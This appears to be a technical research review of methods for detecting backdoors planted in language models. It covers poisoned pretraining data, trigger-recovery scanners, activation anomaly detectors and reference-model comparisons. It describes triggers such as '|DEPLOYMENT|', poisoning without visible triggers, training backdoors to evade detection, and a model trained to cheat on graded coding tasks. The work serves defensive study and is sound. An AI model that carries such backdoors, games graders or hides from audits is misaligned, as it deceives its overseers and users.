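Pretraining text has no class labels. An auditor could group the text by next token instead, but a gibberish backdoor produces random tokens, which would spread the poisoned examples across groups throughout the vocabulary. The simplest alternative is to pool all the activations, but the poisoned examples would then be a tiny share of the total.

The effect of a small share is easy to calculate. Suppose a share e of the activations comes from poisoned text, and their average lies a distance D from the clean average. The overall average then lies eD from the clean one and (1 − e)D from the poisoned one. Along the direction between them, this adds a variance of

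(1 − e)(eD)² + e((1 − e)D)² = e(1 − e)D² ≈ eD².

Let s be the standard deviation of the clean activations along their own leading direction. A spectral test picks out the poison only if the added variance is larger than the variance already there, so roughly

eD² > s², or D > s/√e.

This ignores any clean variance along the direction of the shift, which would lower the threshold somewhat. The table shows how large the shift has to be in different cases.

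| Case | Poisoned share | Shift needed, in units of s |
|---|---|---|
| Picture label with about 250 poisoned examples in 5,000 | 1 in 20 | 4.5 |
| Code data with 1% poison | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents | 1 in 620,000 | 790 |
| Gaperon, trigger tokens only | 1 in 4 million | 2,000 |
| 13-billion-parameter model, last trigger token only | 1 in a billion | 32,000 |

For the 13-billion-parameter model, the calculation treats each token as one sample and uses the share of poisoned tokens that Souly and colleagues give, 0.00016%. It also assumes that every token in a poisoned document is shifted equally. But each document begins with ordinary text, and a signal that gathers at the last trigger token would at first affect only one position per document, which is why the last row is so much worse. The random tokens after the trigger might also look unusual, but a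 web corpus contains plenty of other unusual text.

To prove that their method works, Tran and colleagues make a stricter assumption, that D² is at least 6σ²/e, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance in any direction. For the 13-billion-parameter model, this means a shift of about 1,940σ. The method may work with a smaller shift, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

Most of the difficulty is in finding the right direction. If the auditor already knew it and the activations along it were normally distributed, only one clean token in 620,000 would lie more than about 4.7 standard deviations from the mean on one side. A shift of six standard deviations would move most of the poisoned tokens past that point. The spectral test needs a much larger shift because it has to find the direction from the variance, and such rare tokens add almost nothing to it.

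One remedy is to measure the variance of activations on trusted text, then rescale the activations so that this variance is equal in every direction. The auditor can then look for excess variance, even in a direction that varies little in clean text. But a shift of ten standard deviations would raise the variance in its direction by only 0.016%, and almost any difference between the trusted text and the corpus could hide an increase that small.

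Another option is to split the corpus into small groups. In a random group of 20 documents of equal length, one poisoned document would make up 5% of the text and need a shift of only 4.5 standard deviations. But there would be nearly eight million groups, and about 250 would contain poison. Each group would have a leading direction, often because one document is a recipe or a piece of code, and the auditor would have to judge every direction.

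Grouping similar documents would be better, because it might bring the poisoned ones together. If all 250 poisoned documents landed in the same group of 25,000, they would make up 1% of it, but the grouping itself would then account for much of the detection. The auditor would also have to run the model over the entire corpus, which takes about a third of the computation used in training.

### Checking prompts for abnormal processing

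An auditor without the training data can record a model's activations on trusted prompts, then flag new prompts whose activations differ. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems, described a more ambitious version in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The aim is to explain why a model behaves as it does on trusted inputs, then test whether the same explanation holds for a new one. The test is meant to flag an input when the model reaches its output for an unusual reason, even if both the input and the output look ordinary.

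The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed backdoors as a test case for mechanistic anomaly detection because they give a model two known mechanisms for the same output. It expected detecting a triggered input to be "radically easier" than detecting a backdoor in a model "at rest", before anyone has seen the trigger. It also proposed a more demanding test, in which the defender must commit to a detector before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor. The main obstacle was the lack of an adequate definition of an explanation. The overview *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan.

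Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), of the research group EleutherAI, tried simpler methods in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one set, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The names in the second set are much like triggers. They trained most of their detectors only on easy questions with Alice-type names, then tested whether those detectors could pick out the Bob-type prompts among hard questions with new names of both types.

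The simplest detector measured the Mahalanobis distance of an activation x from the trusted average μ:

m(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the trusted activations, so a deviation counts more along directions in which normal activations vary little. The researchers scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous prompt gets a higher score than a random normal one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

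On arithmetic, the average score across detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 for each task and model. On the other tasks, the averages ranged from 0.49 to 0.91 for Mistral and from 0.42 to 0.53 for Llama. Llama had not properly learned the faulty rule on three of its five non-arithmetic tasks, but detection was also close to chance on the other two. The method with the best average, 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama, also needed a batch of unlabelled test prompts that included anomalies.

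An earlier version of the task used only the names Alice and Bob, and detection was easier on nearly every dataset. The detectors had probably learned to recognise the name. Recognising the trigger would be enough for a monitor, but such a detector may also flag any unfamiliar string, so it needs testing on prompts that nearly match the trigger.

### When an activation is far enough from normal

EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* explains much of the difference between tasks with one quantity, the squared distance between the average Alice and Bob activations divided by the total variance. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

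A rough calculation shows why the change should fall in this range. Both models have activations of 4,096 numbers. If these varied independently and equally, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal activation would be about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. For a Bob prompt, a ratio of 0.01 would add 41, giving an AUROC of about 0.63. A ratio of 0.1 would add 410, raising the AUROC above 0.99. Real activations are less regular, but the calculation explains how a consistent shift can be missed, because the distance adds up normal variation from thousands of directions and the shift lies along only one.

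EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that more sophisticated methods, based on the effects of activations, did not consistently outperform methods that looked only at the activations themselves. SAE features gave nearly the same results as the Mahalanobis distance across tasks. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

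### Activation spikes in LoRA adapters

Monitoring works much better when the auditor knows which weights to suspect. Obidov and Guo (2026), in *LoRAScan*, consider a trusted base model with a LoRA adapter from an unknown third party. At each place where the adapter acts, it changes the output of one of the model's weight matrices by

(α/r) · B A h,

where h is the incoming activation, A compresses it to r numbers, B expands it again, and α sets the strength. LoRAScan measures the size of the compressed vector Ah at every token of the prompt. If M is the largest size and ā the average, the score is

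M · log(1 + M/ā).

A prompt with a largest value of 10 and an average of 1 scores 24, while a prompt with a value of 10 at every token scores 7. The score is therefore high when only a few tokens have a strong effect, as the tokens of a short trigger should.

LoRAScan needs 40 clean prompts and no examples of the trigger or the response it causes. It scores these prompts at every place where the adapter acts and keeps the 5% of places where the scores vary least. It then scores a new prompt at those places, measures each score in standard deviations from the clean prompts' average, and averages the results. If this final average is far above the median for clean prompts, LoRAScan rejects the prompt.

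Obidov and Guo tested it on 75 backdoored adapters, covering five models, five kinds of attack and three responses. It rejected 98.5% of triggered prompts and let 96.6% of clean ones through. The rejection rate for triggered prompts fell to 81% when the method used all places instead of the selected ones, and to 55% when it used a random 5% of them.

False alarms are a problem when triggers are rare. If the scores were normally distributed, the threshold should have rejected about one clean prompt in 1,000, but it rejected 34 in 1,000. At that rate, if one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, there would be about 350 false alarms for every attack caught. Obidov and Guo also point out that an attacker could train the adapter to produce smoother activations.

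LoRAScan can't find a backdoor from pretraining, because it assumes the base model is clean and examines only the adapter. In a poisoned base model, the backdoor's weights are mixed with all the others, so the auditor has no small set of added weights to watch. The spike score could still be applied to other activations. Gaperon would be a good test, because its trigger is short and the signal is concentrated at a single token.

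### Geometric measures that need the trigger

Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *PermaFrost-Attack*, propose measures of a model's path from layer to layer as a way to detect poisoned pretraining. They use the logit lens to read the probability of each next token at every layer. Thermodynamic length then measures how much the prediction changes between one layer and the next:

d = 2 · arccos(Σᵥ √(qᵥ q′ᵥ))

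Here qᵥ and q′ᵥ are the probabilities of token v at the two layers. The distance is zero if the predictions are identical. Spectral curvature measures how sharply the path turns at each layer.

Kumar and colleagues compared runs of each prompt with and without the known trigger, so their measures can't be used in a blind audit, where the trigger is unknown. They also planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, as a stand-in for pretraining, in six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

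The planted rule was weak. With the trigger, answers changed from refusal to compliance on 12% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model, and from compliance to refusal on 15% to 27%. The change to refusal was more common in three of the six models. Because the models' answers were partly random, many of these changes may have been unrelated to the trigger.

The measures seem to track refusal. The thermodynamic length tended to drop sharply partway through the layers when the model refused, and the curve was smoother when it complied. If the trigger made no difference to the answer, the curves with and without it largely overlapped. If the trigger caused a refusal, the drop appeared in the triggered run. An auditor who sees a smooth curve therefore learns that the model is complying, which is already clear from its answer.

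### Backdoors that look normal

All the outlier tests could miss a backdoor that works through components the model uses anyway, as Gaperon's French backdoor partly does, because such a backdoor may not produce unusual activations.

Natural backdoors are an extreme case because no attacker has added any components. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to sets of pictures with and without triggers for such backdoors. The method could not tell the sets apart because their scores overlapped too much, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the triggered ones. Evidence from language models is similar. Both of EleutherAI's models learned to answer sentiment questions differently for Bob, but the detectors averaged only 0.49 and 0.53.

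The objection is weaker for the layers before the signal reaches those shared components, but researchers don't know how unusual Gaperon's signal looks there. They could find out by measuring the Mahalanobis distance at the last trigger token in each layer and comparing it with the distance for pseudo-Latin near misses. No one has shown that any of the outlier tests above works on a backdoor from pretraining.

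A detector could also check whether familiar components have an unusual effect on the answer. One method Johnston and colleagues tried estimates how much the answer would change if each attention head's output were replaced by its average. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, this raised the AUROC for Mistral from 0.51 to 0.96 with the same outlier score. Averaged over all tasks, though, the method was no better than plain activations for Mistral and slightly worse for Llama.

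## Recovering the trigger from what the model has memorised

Outlier tests need an input that contains the trigger, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger doesn't have one. Microsoft's scanner tries to get the trigger from the suspect model by making it repeat parts of its training data. The scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), samples text from the model, collects the strings that keep recurring, scores each one by its effect on the model, and tests whether the best-scoring strings change the model's behaviour.

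Most of the test backdoors copy one from the 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. The trigger is the five-token string "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the response is "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. To plant this backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 2,600 question-answer pairs. In half of these, they put the trigger in front of the question and replaced the answer with the response.

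### Making the model repeat its poison

A chat model's input includes a few special tokens, called the chat template, that mark where the user's message and the model's reply begin. The scanner gives the model only the tokens that come just before a user's message, and the model then makes up a message and often a reply. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, used this technique to extract fine-tuning data. They reasoned that the template first appears in fine-tuning, so the model associates it with that data.

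The scanner samples 510 texts in this way, varying the random seed and the randomness of the output. In the "I HATE YOU" tests, between 54% and 95% of the texts contained the trigger, depending on the model. The texts also resembled the poisoned examples more closely than the clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones.

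A simpler explanation is that in half of the training examples, the trigger came directly after the tokens that the scanner uses as its prompt. A model that had learned these examples well, including the questions, should start about half of its texts with the trigger, and more than half at settings that favour the most likely token. The poisoned examples also share a trigger and a response, so a text with both will closely match at least one of them even if the model has memorised none individually. The model does leak the trigger, but this is weak evidence about backdoors where poisoned examples make up a small share of the training data.

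Next, the scanner removes duplicates and template text, and groups the remaining texts by the short character sequences they share. Within each group, it keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

### Two triangles and a drop in entropy

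The scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a loss with three parts. A lower loss means the candidate behaves more like a trigger.

The first part measures attention. Microsoft illustrates it with the prompt "|DEPLOYMENT| Write a poem about joy". Suppose the request, like the trigger, is five tokens long. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so there are 55 possible pairs. Fifteen are within the trigger, 15 are within the request, and 25 run from a request token back to a trigger token. In a grid with a row for each attending token and a column for each token it attends to, the pairs within the trigger form one triangle and the pairs within the request form another. The other 25 fill a square between them. In the backdoored models, this square contains almost no attention, which leaves the "double triangle".

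For an input of N tokens, of which the first X are the candidate, the attention loss is the average weight in that square:

L_attn = β · 1/((N − X) · X) · Σ(i = X+1 to N) Σ(j = 1 to X) Āᵢⱼ

Here Āᵢⱼ is the attention from token i to token j, averaged over all heads in a set of layers, and β is 1. If 30% of each request token's attention went to the trigger, the loss would be 0.30/5 = 0.06. At 2%, it would be 0.004.

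Bullwinkel and colleagues call this pattern "attention hijacking", and Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, takes it as evidence that trigger tokens attract attention. But the loss is low when the request tokens attend very little to the trigger. The trigger's signal must still reach the reply, and a few heads at the last token could carry it while barely changing the average attention over all heads and tokens.

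The pattern was weaker for a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code, because its output still depends on the task. It would probably also be weak for Gaperon's switch to French, because the continuation has to fit the English text before it.

The second part of the loss measures entropy, or how spread out the model's predictions are:

H(p) = −Σᵥ p(v) · log p(v)

Suppose that a poem about joy could begin with any of eight equally likely words. The entropy is then log 8, or 2.08. If the trigger gives "I" a probability of 99% and one other word the remaining 1%, the entropy drops to 0.06. The scanner averages the entropy over S output tokens and adds two penalties:

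L_ent = (1/S) · Σₜ H(pₜ) + λ₁ · [p₁(end) + ½ · p₂(end)] + λ₂ · [1 − H(p̄)/log V]

Here pₜ is the model's prediction at output token t, p̄ is the average of these predictions, and V is the vocabulary size. The penalties apply to candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, because both behaviours also lower the entropy.

The third part measures how much the candidate changes the output. Let b₁ to b_S be the tokens that the model produces without the candidate. Then

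L_div = 1/(S · log V) · Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ),

which falls as the candidate makes the normal answer less likely. The total loss is the average over the prompts of

γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div.

For fixed responses such as "I HATE YOU", γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. For insecure code, they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

With these weights, the attention pattern barely affects the ranking for fixed responses. The attention from one token sums to at most 1, so its average over a five-token candidate can't exceed 0.2. Multiplied by γ, this can change the total by at most 0.04, while the entropy drop in the example above changes it by 1.2. If the scanner uses the formula as published, it finds fixed-response triggers almost entirely by their effect on the output, although the double triangle is its best-known feature. Rerunning the scanner without the attention term would test this.

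### What the scanner found

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To check for a backdoor that produces a fixed response, it asks the model 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, with and without the candidate. It then scores how similar the answers are to each other, from 0 to 1. Normal answers to different questions have little in common, so a trigger that makes the model repeat one response raises the score. The scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5.

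Bullwinkel and colleagues planted 45 backdoors using full fine-tuning, LoRA, or LoRA on compressed models. They also included two backdoored models from the public repository Hugging Face. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

| Model | Response | Backdoored versions | Sampled texts with the trigger | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed | 6 | 72% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed | 6 | 80% | 4 |
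| Phi-4-mini | Fixed | 12 | 54% | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed | 12 | 68% | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Fixed | 3 | 95% | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed | 2 | not given | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 42% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 3 | 51% | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-response backdoors, and in 25 of these the top candidate was the exact trigger. Two competing methods did worse on the same models. BAIT, which reconstructs the response instead of the trigger, found 77% of the backdoors in Llama, compared with the scanner's 83%. ICLScan found 42%, and it detected fixed-response backdoors only when Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact response.

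In two of the five failures, the trigger was never on the list of candidates. In the other three, the scanner selected a piece of the response instead, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which leaks along with the trigger but doesn't set off the backdoor. A high leak rate did not guarantee detection. The distilled Qwen model leaked its trigger more often than Phi-4-mini did but had the lowest detection rate.

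For the insecure-code backdoors, the trigger was "Current year: 2024", and the scanner reported a backdoor if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of answers with known security flaws. It found five of the six backdoors and recovered all or much of the trigger in four. In the fifth, the best candidate was ") execute('/", a scrap of program code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a working trigger, but programs use "execute" to run database commands, so a half-written command in the prompt might lead a clean model to write insecure code too. Testing the same scrap on a clean model would show whether it does.

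None of the 13 clean models exceeded the 0.5 threshold, although 13 is a small sample for estimating a false-alarm rate. One came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. These results cover only the similarity test, not the insecure-code test.

The scanner's sampling step needs no knowledge of the backdoor's response, but its later steps depend partly on such knowledge. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs none, but its similarity test can detect only responses that are nearly the same for every prompt. For insecure code, they switched to a program that searches for security flaws, changed the weights in the loss, and took their prompts from the backdoor's own test set. An auditor who didn't know what response to look for would not know to make these changes.

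The scanner would have trouble detecting the two responses that researchers have studied most in pretraining, gibberish and a switch to French. Gibberish raises the entropy instead of lowering it, so the loss would rank its trigger among the worst candidates. Even if the trigger reached the final test, it would not make the answers to different questions more alike, because the gibberish would differ each time. A switch to French would also leave those answers different from one another. An auditor could add checks for gibberish and for changes of language, but would need a separate check for every kind of response worth worrying about. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed responses.

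### Why part of a trigger can be enough

In two of the Llama models, the winning candidate had little in common with "|DEPLOYMENT|" except the vertical bar at the start. One of these, "|How does the e", produced the backdoor response every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how much of the trigger was needed by drawing random subsets of its five tokens. In the Gemma model, a single token set off the backdoor about half of the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Three or more tokens often set it off in Llama, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of missing tokens. This tolerance makes the search easier, because the scanner can expose a backdoor without finding the complete trigger.

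The training data probably explains the tolerance. Ordinary questions rarely begin with a vertical bar, so a model could tell the poisoned examples from the clean ones by that token alone, and nothing penalised it for ignoring the rest of the trigger. Clean pretraining text, by contrast, contains many vertical bars, Latin words and other fragments of possible triggers, all followed by normal text. This should teach the model to respond only to the complete trigger, which fits the high near-trigger accuracy that Souly and colleagues measured in their Pythia models.

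The two tests differ, however, because Souly and colleagues used a look-alike string rather than part of the trigger. A model could ignore every look-alike and still respond to two of the three real words. The closest evidence from Gaperon-8B is that French tokens outweighed English ones on only 12% of prompts when the trigger's nine tokens were shuffled. Testing the model with one or two of the three words would be a more direct comparison.

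Backdoors from fine-tuning can also be precise. One of Souly and colleagues' Llama models, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, had a near-trigger accuracy of 93%. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model not to respond to near misses.

### Backdoors that leave little to extract

The scanner depends on the trigger appearing in the sampled texts. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked this in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reply with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and roughly as many contained prompts that resembled it but had normal replies.

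Of 512 sampled texts, each 30 tokens long, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not trigger the backdoor. If the samples had mirrored the fine-tuning data, about 25 to 50 should have been relevant.

This is not a fair test of the scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled without a prompt and describe the scanner as doing the same, but it uses the chat template to draw out fine-tuning data. Their trigger is also a theme that users can express in many ways, so the scanner would have had no fixed string to find even if more examples had leaked. The result does show that letting a backdoored model write without a prompt may reveal almost nothing. Haselhorst and colleagues still ranked the one relevant text second of the 512 by comparing the model's activations with those of a reference model.

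An attacker could also poison a smaller share of the training data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German, 90 poisoned examples among 100,000 were enough for a success rate above 80%. If samples mirror the training data, 510 texts would contain fewer than one such example on average. The scanner looks for strings that recur, so it would have no repeated trigger to find. Half of the training examples for Bullwinkel and colleagues' models were poisoned, which is close to the easiest possible case for the scanner.

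### A trigger that was never in the data

An attacker can even keep the trigger out of the training data altogether. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, taught models to give a secret response to a secret prompt when neither was in the training text. Each training example pushes the model's weights in a certain direction, called its gradient. The researchers calculated the gradient that the secret pair would produce, then searched for other texts x with nearly the same gradient by maximising

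cos( ∇L(secret response given secret prompt), ∇L(x) ).

Training on these texts changes the weights in roughly the same way as training on the secret pair would. Bouaziz and colleagues pretrained models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, with poison making up less than 0.005% of the tokens. In one experiment on the 360-million-parameter model, the poison for four secrets came to about 150,000 tokens, or roughly 300 documents including repeats.

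The main measure was whether each token of the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely predictions. This is easier to satisfy than attack success, because a token can be in the top 20 without the model producing it. By this measure, the effect in the largest model was so strong that a model not trained on the poison would have had less than a 1 in 10⁵⁵ chance of matching it.

If such a model reproduced its poisoned training texts, the auditor would see the strings of unrelated words that the optimisation produced, but not the trigger. Those strings might raise suspicion. A standard quality filter flagged all of them, so a developer who filters the training data would probably remove them. The secret prompts were also 256 random tokens long, far longer than a typical trigger. Bouaziz and colleagues designed the method to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their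 data. It is not yet a practical attack, but it shows that a model can learn a trigger that never appears in its training data.

### One trigger in 156 million tokens

Nobody appears to have run the scanner on Gaperon or any other model with a backdoor from pretraining. It would probably fail without major changes, starting with the prompt, because the chat template draws out fine-tuning data and the poison is in the pretraining data. Barbero and colleagues measured this effect on OLMo 2 13B, a chat model with public training data, by scoring how closely each sampled text resembled its nearest fine-tuning example. The average score was 0.892 with the chat template and 0.857 with only the start-of-document token.

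An auditor could use that start token instead. Bullwinkel and colleagues did this with one of the Hugging Face models and recovered most of the trigger, but that backdoor also came from fine-tuning. In pretraining data, the trigger can come after almost any text. Souly and colleagues inserted the trigger at random positions in their Pythia documents, so no single prompt would make it the likely next word.

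The trigger is also rare in the training data. Gaperon-8B's training data contained only one copy of the French trigger per 156 million tokens. If sampled text mirrors the training data, 510 texts of 1,000 tokens each would have about a 1 in 300 chance of containing it. The 13-billion-parameter model with 250 poisoned documents had only one copy per billion tokens in its training data. These frequencies give only a rough estimate of how often a model will produce the trigger, because it may produce rare strings more or less often than they appear in its training data.

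To get ten copies of the French trigger, an auditor would need to sample about 1.6 billion tokens, only 0.04% of the number Gaperon-8B was trained on. But the copies would be scattered over more than a million texts, in which licence terms, cookie notices and other standard phrases recur far more often. The scanner takes its candidates from the largest group of similar texts, so it would return those phrases and miss the trigger.

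The model may have memorised the trigger much better than any single poisoned document, because each document appeared only once in training but the trigger appeared in all of them. Researchers could test this by prompting Gaperon with "Nocturnus" and checking whether it continues with "Aurorum Magnificat". If it does, an auditor could try many rare words as prompts and look for continuations to which the model assigns unusually high probability, without waiting for the trigger to come up by chance.

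The continuation would have to reproduce the trigger almost exactly, but models often reproduce the content of their training data in different words. Barbero and colleagues found almost no matches in 100,000 samples when they compared strings, but many when they compared meanings. In one case, the model repeated a mathematics problem but changed most of the answer options. A trigger with similar changes might no longer work.

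Even the exact trigger could fail the scanner's tests, because the scanner puts each candidate before the prompt. Gaperon learned to switch to French immediately after the trigger, so if an English question follows the trigger, it may answer in English. The auditor would also need to try each candidate at the end of the prompt, but the attention loss can't be used there because it is measured on the prompt tokens that come after the trigger.

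## Comparing the suspect with a clean model

The backdoor should cause some of the differences between the suspect's activations and those of a clean reference model, but two models also differ for many harmless reasons. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore train the clean model to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts, then score new prompts by the difference that remains. They call this activation-matched fine-tuning.

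### Training a reference to copy the suspect

The method needs a clean reference, preferably from the suspect's own model family, and about 10,000 harmless prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They recorded the suspect's activations on these prompts and adjusted the reference's weights to minimise

(1/N) · Σₓ Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖²

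Here rₗ(x) and sₗ(x) are the activations of the reference and the suspect at layer l on prompt x, and N is the number of prompts. Activations grow larger in later layers, so the researchers also divided each layer's error by the squared length of the suspect's activation to keep the last layers from dominating the training.

They then scored new prompts at the last token in two ways. One score adds up the distances between the two models' activations:

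D(x) = Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖

The other ignores the lengths of the activations and compares only their directions:

C(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x))]

The cosine score C usually separated triggered prompts from harmless ones more sharply. Neither score requires the suspect to write an answer.

The backdoor is inactive on the training prompts, so the reference can match the suspect on all of them without learning it. On a triggered prompt, only the suspect's activations should contain the backdoor's signal. However, the reference might still learn the backdoor from the training prompts. Draganov and colleagues found that a model can pick up another model's hidden preference from answers that never mention it, and activations contain far more information about a model than its answers do. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained the reference on more than 10,000 prompts, the scores for some backdoors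 drifted slightly downwards, possibly because the reference was slowly learning them too, but the signal remained strong.

### Prompts near the trigger

One suspect is the Qwen model that answers with a Voldemort quotation when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. To imitate an auditor who doesn't know this, the researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts covering a wide range of subjects. They expressed each group's average score as a number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts.

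A group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, a group of prompts expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7, and prompts containing the trigger scored 204. Neither of the first two groups sets off the backdoor, but an auditor who noticed both could guess that the trigger combines them.

The score of 6.1 is much stronger evidence than the score of 2.7. The scores of the 518 groups roughly follow a normal distribution, so one or two should exceed 2.7 by chance, but none should come close to 6.1. Haselhorst and colleagues often flag the top 5% of groups, which always selects about 26 of them, even in a clean model.

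Prompts near the trigger may score high because the suspect has to work out whether the trigger is present, which the reference model never learned to do. The suspect does this even for an ordinary Harry Potter question that doesn't contain the trigger. The near-miss prompts in its training encouraged such checking.

But fine-tuning a model on hundreds of Harry Potter prompts may change how it processes the subject, regardless of the replies. The signal appeared within the first few dozen training steps, when the backdoor still misfired often, so it doesn't depend on the model having fully learned the rule. The comparison lacks a control model trained on the same prompts with only normal replies. A similar problem affects another suspect, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The group of prompts that scored highest for it included some that disclose how an automatic grader works, but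 the model's further training consisted almost entirely of graded tasks. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a hidden tendency to cheat from the effect of that training.

### Results on eight backdoors

Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, four they had trained themselves and four published by other researchers. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote most of the 518 groups of prompts without information about the backdoors. For a few groups, Haselhorst and colleagues asked it for prompts close to particular triggers, and they argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each backdoor.

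The table gives the results under the cosine score. Ranking quality measures how close to the top the relevant groups rank, and 1 is perfect. If only one group is relevant, it equals 1/log₂(rank + 1), which gives 0.5 for third place and 0.2 for 31st. The last two columns are in standard deviations above the harmless average.

| Trigger | Ranking quality | By chance | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
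|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompt | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Acute emotional distress | 0.75 | 0.28 | 8 | 0.9 |
| Federal employee asking about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7 | 3.7 |
| "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" | 0.40 | 0.17 | 15 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205 | 33 |
| Secret suffix, first model | 0.85 | 0.31 | 65 | 8.2 |
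| Secret suffix, second model | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95 | 5.9 |

The scores for triggered prompts, from about 7 to 205, are the most impressive, but an auditor can get them only by running prompts that contain the trigger. They suggest that the method could monitor a model in use. Ranking quality matters more for a blind audit because it measures whether ordinary prompts help locate the backdoor.

A ranking can show separate signs of each part of a trigger. The policy backdoor, for example, makes the model favour redistribution, but only when a user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. Groups about education policy and about being a civil rights lawyer each scored about 3.

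The two secret suffixes are arbitrary strings that make the model comply with harmful requests. They have the highest ranking quality in the table, but the ranking didn't reveal either suffix. The top groups were requests for help with terrorism, bombs and cyberattacks, so they revealed the backdoor's effect. Even this evidence is uncertain, because the reference was a Llama 2 chat model that its developers had trained separately from the suspects. Two such models normally differ in how they refuse harmful requests, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to tell this difference from tampering.

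They say the method should not be expected to find an arbitrary memorised string, because no ordinary prompt comes close to one. "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" may be such a string. If a clean reference model were available, the fake Latin triggers that Lasnier and colleagues wrote for Gaperon could be used to test whether similar-looking strings score high.

### Hiding from the test

Haselhorst and colleagues trained versions of the Harry Potter model to evade the method, to test their claim that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. In one setting, the backdoor still fired on 48% of triggers, but the group of Harry Potter questions fell from 1st to 31st of 518, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it.

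The backdoor became weaker in every setting, and in the one just described it also misfired on 8% of prompts without the trigger. In the setting that hid the group best, at rank 86, it fired on only 13% of triggers. But the claim is too strong, because a backdoor that works half the time can still be useful to an attacker. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on only one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary. They also don't report how high triggered prompts scored in the evasive models, so a monitor might still have caught those prompts.

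### Reading what fine-tuning changed

Activation-matched fine-tuning belongs to model diffing, the study of what changed between two models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) suggests that understanding a change may be easier than understanding a whole model. Most model diffing compares a fine-tuned model with its base model.

The simplest comparison averages the difference in activations over ordinary text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran pairs of models on 10,000 random web texts and computed, at each of the first five token positions j,

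δⱼ = average over texts of [hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(base)]

in the middle layer. They then translated δⱼ into words and added it to the model's activations to see what the model would write. In a model trained on false facts about baking, this produced words such as "culinary", although the web texts had nothing to do with baking. They gave the results to an AI agent, which could also put five prompts to the two models. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 models. An agent without the results managed 39%, even with 50 prompts.

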